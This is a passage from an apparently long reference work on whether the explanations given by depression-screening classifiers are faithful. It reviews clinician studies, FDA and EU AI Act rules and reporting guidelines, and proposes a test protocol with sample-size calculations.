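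A longer description of the tool made no difference to these decisions. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which apparently uses the same survey, found that the longer description didn't affect physicians' confidence or their view of the tool's effectiveness either. Both results concern a description of the tool in general, not explanations of single predictions. The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment measures agreement, not accuracy.

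Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* (2020) reports a survey in which clinicians' decisions depended heavily on which features an individual risk flag highlighted, not only on whether there was a flag. An unfaithful list of features could therefore change a patient's care even if the risk score was correct.

A psychiatrist who agrees with a classifier may have been swayed by its output, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement confirms the prediction. In *DepressLLM* (2025), two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which a language model's high-confidence prediction contradicted the person's PHQ-9 result. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. The questionnaire results may well have been wrong, since people can understate their symptoms. But the psychiatrists also commented on the model's reasoning,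 which may have persuaded them. Asking other psychiatrists to judge the same texts without the prediction or the explanation would help show whether it did.

### An experiment with lay users

Bottesch, Terhorst and Förster, in *Unlocking Empowerment*, studied explanations of depression-risk predictions, but for a self-help app. They recruited 409 German-speaking adults online and showed each a prediction for a hypothetical user, based on phone data and self-reports about topics such as sleep. One group saw only the prediction, a second also saw a LIME explanation, and a third also saw a counterfactual, which described changes that would have led to a different prediction.

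Counterfactual explanations significantly increased people's intention to use the app and their sense that they understood their mental health and could improve it. LIME explanations did not, and neither type changed people's intention to act on the app's output.

These results don't carry over to clinicians, who have to decide whether a particular patient needs an assessment or treatment. The participants had no such decision to make and weren't looking at their own data, and the experiment didn't measure whether they could recognise a wrong prediction. A clinician would also have medical knowledge and could question the patient, either of which could change the effect of an explanation.

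The increased sense of control isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a counterfactual about sleep describes what would change the app's prediction, and sleeping better might not reduce the person's actual risk.

### Whether explanations of single cases belong in care

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They preferred to rely on thorough validation of a model's accuracy, and thought explanations were more useful for checking how a model behaves overall. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

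Ghassemi, who also co-wrote the dermatology study, told Zewe that both AI and explanations can trigger *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first led to worse results when that answer was wrong. Zewe's article suggests asking users for their own diagnosis first, then using AI to propose other possibilities.

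The opposing view is that clinicians need reasons to recognise the cases a model gets wrong. A psychiatrist can't tell from a validated accuracy of 85% whether this patient is among the other 15%. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concerns that clinicians may defer more to a system whose workings they can't see. Some evidence also suggests that explanations of wrong predictions can help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people who had misjudged a radiology report sometimes corrected their answer after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong.

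Clinicians also have to talk with patients, and someone flagged for depression will probably ask why. "The program is usually right" is a poor answer, but an unfaithful explanation is worse. If Ellie's question caused the flag, a clinician who attributes it to the patient's remark about waking at four is misinforming them. The clinician could instead discuss that remark as possible evidence of depression, without presenting it as the reason for the flag. This would meet much of the need for a conversation, but it wouldn't help the clinician find errors in the classifier.

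Current evidence favors Ghassemi and colleagues' argument against showing explanations by default. Written reasons often make people more likely to follow wrong advice, and the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' study did little to expose a known bias. But validation has to include new clinics and interviewers, because a classifier that relies on Ellie's questions could look accurate on any test set drawn from her interviews.

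These experiments don't rule out that faithful explanations could help clinicians, because hardly any of them measured faithfulness. A fairer test would show two groups of clinicians the same predictions, one group with faithful explanations and the other with equally plausible but unfaithful ones, and compare how many wrong predictions each group catches.

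## The evidence to require before clinical use

Neither US nor EU regulators currently require developers to show that a classifier's explanation is faithful. Both want clinicians to understand the software's output, but a plausible, unfaithful heatmap could meet that requirement.

### US rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some decision support for clinicians doesn't count, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on where it draws the line. According to a transcript of the guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet four criteria to stay outside the device rules:

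- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
- It supports a clinician's judgement and doesn't issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Many depression classifiers would fail the first criterion. One of FDA's examples of a device analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis, and software that analyses voices to detect depression does much the same thing. EEG classifiers would also fail. A classifier that uses transcripts is more likely to pass, although FDA might treat the label "depressed" on its own as a specific diagnosis.

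The fourth criterion is the closest FDA comes to asking for an explanation. FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show relevant information for each patient, including any missing inputs. Some developers may need to run usability tests. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because clinicians can't find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

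A list of the variables that influenced a recommendation can be wrong about what the software used, and the FDA doesn't ask developers to test whether the list is accurate. A usability test would show whether clinicians understand the list, but they could understand it even if it were false.

Another example is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA counts it as a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A developer could add both, and a psychiatrist would find them useful. But the ranking might hardly depend on the studies shown, just as a language model can cite a document that didn't affect its answer.

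Explanations help software qualify for an exemption from the FDA's device rules, so a persuasive but unfaithful one could help a classifier avoid the review most likely to examine the explanation.

Software that does count as a device may need much more evidence. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) defines mental health diagnostics to cover anything intended to contribute to a patient's assessment, which is broad enough to include depression screening. The clinical evidence for mental health devices includes well-controlled prospective trials, and human factors testing checks that people can use a device safely, but neither would establish that an explanation matches the model.

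FDA has little experience with such products. The same document states that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices FDA had authorised was for mental health, which is not quite right if autism counts, because FDA's list includes six AI aids for diagnosing it, according to *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a mental health app. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), the same company's tracker, found no FDA guidance specific to digital mental health as of September 2026.

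In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which would include a language model that writes reasons for its depression scores. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of responses, some of which Reuter (2026) describes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. However, FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence.

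### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main transparency duties on "high-risk" systems. Most AI medical devices fall into this group because an outside body must assess them before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside it.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as clinics, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If a developer wrote that a heatmap shows the reasons for a score when it doesn't, the instructions would arguably be incorrect. But Article 13 doesn't require anyone to run the test that would reveal the error.

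Under *Recital 72*, part of the introductory text of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. That is closer to faithfulness than being able to interpret an output, but recitals only help people interpret the law and don't create duties of their own.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to depression classifiers yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal that could reduce these duties before then by applying the AI Act to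 medical devices only to a limited extent.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The right covers the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, so it doesn't cover a depression classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the duty to explain falls on whoever used the output to make the decision, not on the developer (agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*). A clinic might therefore have to explain a score using only the heatmap its supplier provided. The law doesn't specify what information an explanation must contain (business manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, 2025).

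### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines are checklists for research papers, not rules on whether a product may be used. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. DECIDE-AI covers early studies of AI decision support in real care, and researchers who follow it describe what the system shows its users and how usable they find it. Neither guideline requires a test of faithfulness.

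Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should give enough detail about the full model for others to evaluate it. This is useful here because an outside researcher with access to the model can edit transcripts and measure the effects, whether or not the original researchers did.

| Rule or guideline | Asks for an explanation? | Must people understand it? | Asks for proof of faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance | the basis for each recommendation, if the software is to stay outside the device rules | yes | no |
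| AI Act, Article 13 | information that helps explain the output, where applicable | yes | no |
| AI Act, Article 86 | yes, for some decisions | yes | no |
| TRIPOD+AI | no, but asks for details of the model | no | no |
| DECIDE-AI | no, but asks how users see the output | asks about usability | no |

### A proposed test protocol

The protocol below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. It is for a classifier that reads interviews and gives an explanation for each patient.

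#### 1. Name the claim

The testers first restate the explanation as a claim that could be false. "Insomnia: 0.10" is too vague to test. It might mean that the output would fall by 0.10 if the patient slept well but said everything else as before, that the classifier wouldn't have flagged the patient without insomnia, or only that insomnia contributes 0.10 on average over many combinations of symptoms. The supplier should choose one meaning and print it where clinicians will see it.

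If a supplier defines an attribution score as the average effect of many changes, the score may not predict the effect of any particular change. The supplier should therefore report it in the technical documentation rather than show it on a psychiatrist's screen.

#### 2. Use the deployed model

Testers should compute the explanation on the version of the classifier the clinic will use, with the same inputs and cutoff. An explanation of a similar model is not enough, even if the two models are equally accurate.

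Systems built on another company's language model need extra care, because that company may update the model. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the same problem for devices in general. FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model, and has asked how they can detect such updates. An update that leaves accuracy unchanged could still change which symptoms the classifier uses, so the classifier's supplier should repeat the faithfulness tests after each update.

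#### 3. Predict an effect, then measure it

For each interview, the testers pick a symptom at random and write down the effect that the explanation predicts of removing it, before running the classifier on a version without that symptom. They also test two control edits of similar length, which change something that shouldn't matter, such as a hobby or the wording of an answer.

With 400 interviews, this gives 800 control edits. Suppose that 95% of them change the output by less than 0.03. The testers could then treat any larger change as a real effect, and count a prediction as correct if it meets two conditions. It must be within 0.05 of the measured change, and it must be right about whether there is a real effect. For one invented patient, the results might be:

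| Removed from the interview | Predicted change | Measured change | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| insomnia | −0.10 | −0.08 | yes |
| hopelessness | −0.12 | −0.15 | yes |
| poor appetite | −0.01 | −0.02 | yes |
| past therapy | −0.02 | −0.19 | no |

The last row shows why testers should randomly choose which parts of the input to test, rather than testing only those highlighted in the deepest red. A test of only the highlighted symptoms would have given this explanation a perfect score and missed the part of the input that most affected the classifier's output.

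The success rate also needs a baseline, such as a fixed list that predicts the average effect of each symptom for every patient, regardless of their interview. If the explanation is right 80% of the time and the list is right 78% of the time, a clinician learns almost nothing about the individual patient from the explanation.

#### 4. Plant a shortcut

The testers train two copies of the classifier on altered interviews. In the first copy's training data, the interviewer says "as it happens" in 80% of the interviews with depressed participants and 20% of the others. In the second copy's data, the phrase is equally common in both groups. The testers insert and delete the phrase to confirm that the first copy uses it, then check whether it is identified as an influence in the explanation for the first copy but not the second.

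Passing the planted test shows that the explanation method can reveal this kind of shortcut. The deployed classifier may still use shortcuts, so the testers should also swap the interviewer's prompts in its inputs. An explanation that displays only the patient's words will automatically fail the planted test, which seems fair because it can't show whether the classifier relies on the interviewer's prompts.

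#### 5. Repeat the test in different groups

A good overall result can hide a poor result for one group of patients. Suppose that predictions based on the explanations are correct 86% of the time for 300 English-speaking patients and 62% of the time for 100 Spanish-speaking patients. The overall figure is 80%, but in a clinic that mostly sees Spanish speakers, the explanations would be wrong more than a third of the time. Accuracy could also differ between clinics, sexes or age groups.

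Researchers often skip this kind of check even for accuracy. In *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues (2026) found that only seven of the 35 studies they reviewed had audited their systems for fairness or bias. They describe work by Harrigian and others in which the accuracy of models trained on English fell by 15% on Mandarin or Spanish posts. Their review doesn't cover faithfulness, which could fall by more or less than accuracy.

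#### 6. Decide when to withhold the explanation

The supplier should state in advance when the software will show a score without an explanation. Reasonable cases include:

- The patient speaks a language, or belongs to an age group, for which nobody has tested the explanations.
- Part of the transcript is missing or garbled.
- The explanation changes substantially when the software computes it again.
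- Something the display can't show, such as the interviewer's questions, had a larger effect than anything it can.
- The supplier has updated the model and not yet repeated the tests.

When no reliable explanation is available, the screen should state this. A clinician could mistake a blank space for a fault, or for a sign that the patient has nothing worth noting.

Withholding explanations also makes the success rate look better. If the supplier in the example above withheld explanations from all Spanish speakers, the rate would rise from 80% to 86%, but a quarter of patients would get no explanation. The supplier should therefore report both the success rate and the share of patients who get an explanation.

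### How many interviews a test needs

Suppose that the testers check one prediction per interview and a proportion p of n predictions are correct. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

If a classifier gets 28 of 35 predictions right, its accuracy is 0.80. The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 35) = 0.068, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 93%. With the same accuracy on 400 interviews, the standard error is 0.02 and the interval is 76% to 84%.

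| Interviews | 95% interval if 80% of predictions are correct |
|---|---|
| 35 | 67% to 93% |
| 100 | 72% to 88% |
| 246 | 75% to 85% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

DAIC-WOZ has 35 development interviews, so a test on them couldn't distinguish an explanation that is wrong a third of the time from one that is wrong 7% of the time. (The formula is also a bit optimistic for small samples. Wilson's method, which is more accurate, gives 64% to 90% for the 35 interviews.)

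Testing more symptoms in each interview helps less than one might expect. Eight symptoms in 35 interviews make 280 predictions, but an explanation that is wrong about one of a patient's symptoms is more likely to be wrong about the others. If m is the number of predictions per interview and r is the correlation between their outcomes, the effective number of predictions is:

total predictions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

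With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 280 ÷ 3.1, or about 90. The interval would be 72% to 88%, about the same as from testing one symptom in each of 90 interviews.

These sizes apply to each group. Measuring the success rate to within four points in each of four language groups would take about 1,600 interviews. E-DAIC has only 275, and developers have already used many of them to train their classifiers. Making one symptom edit and two control edits to each of 400 interviews would also produce 1,200 rewritten transcripts for clinicians to check. This is a lot of work, but much less than running a clinical trial.

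### Matching the evidence to the use

Not every use of an explanation justifies that much work. FDA's discussion paper, according to Covington, rates the risk of a generative AI function on two scales. One is how far the software goes beyond giving information towards taking action, and the other is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. FDA suggests that the amount of evidence could increase with the risk, but it doesn't specify how much each level needs. The same idea suits explanations:

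| Use of the explanation | Harm if it is unfaithful | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| a developer looks for faults in the model | missed shortcuts, wasted time | the planted-shortcut test, and an edit to check each suspicion |
| a clinician chooses a follow-up question | a poor question, or neglect of a better one | symptom edits, with the lower end of the interval above 70% in each group |
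| a clinician decides whether to refer a patient | a missed illness or an unnecessary assessment | the same with a limit of 85%, and an experiment in which some predictions are wrong |
| a clinician starts, stops or changes treatment | side effects, or loss of a treatment that was working | all of the above, and a prospective trial that measures patients' outcomes |

The limits of 70% and 85% are judgement calls, and whether an explanation passes them also depends on the sample size. An explanation with 80% of its predictions correct would pass the 70% limit with 400 interviews but fail it with 35. To pass the 85% limit with 400 interviews, it would need about 89% of its predictions to be correct.

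A developer can manage with weak evidence that an explanation is faithful because nobody has to act on the explanation itself. If a heatmap suggests that the classifier uses the word "therapy", the developer can remove the word and check whether the prediction changes, losing only an afternoon if the heatmap was wrong.

When a display is used to prompt follow-up questions, the supplier can avoid most of the testing by claiming less. "The patient said: I wake at four" gives a clinician something worth asking about however the classifier used it, so only the accuracy of the quotation needs checking. "Flagged because the patient wakes at four" is a claim about the classifier and needs testing with the symptom edits. The two displays could look almost identical, so the supplier should also check that clinicians don't read the quotation as the reason for the flag.

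An explanation should probably never change a treatment, because even a faithful one describes the classifier rather than the patient's illness. If it highlights insomnia, the psychiatrist should ask the patient about sleep and base the decision on the answer. A trial would be needed to show that psychiatrists do this in practice and that patients do better.

### Whether this asks more of software than of clinicians

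Clinicians give unfaithful explanations too. A psychiatrist might sincerely attribute a diagnosis to a patient's hopelessness when the patient's slumped posture influenced it more. In Ryan and colleagues' survey, fewer physicians said the AI had changed their decision than the pattern of their decisions implied. Psychiatrists don't have to pass a faithfulness test before explaining a diagnosis to a patient, so it can seem unfair to require one of software.

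An explanation shouldn't be a condition of using a classifier, since thorough validation can be enough, as Ghassemi and colleagues argued. The protocol applies only if the supplier chooses to display explanations, so a supplier who finds the protocol too expensive can leave them out.

Testing a classifier is also far easier than testing a psychiatrist. A tester can run the same interview through a classifier a thousand times, changing one answer each time, without earlier runs affecting later ones. A psychiatrist would recognize the interview by the second reading. Researchers can give different versions of a written case to different psychiatrists, but that estimates an average effect for the group and can't show whether one psychiatrist's stated reason for one decision was true.

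A psychiatrist's mistaken account of a decision affects that psychiatrist's patients, and a colleague may well see the case differently, but a classifier with a misleading explanation could give the same false reason in every clinic that buys it. A psychiatrist who is challenged can also ask the patient another question or reconsider the decision, while a heatmap doesn't change when a clinician questions it.

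Hospitals still apply a double standard if they test software but never examine how their clinicians decide, though this doesn't justify testing software less. When a clinician's stated reasons matter a lot, as in deciding whether to detain someone in hospital, it would be sensible to study those reasons with varied written cases too.
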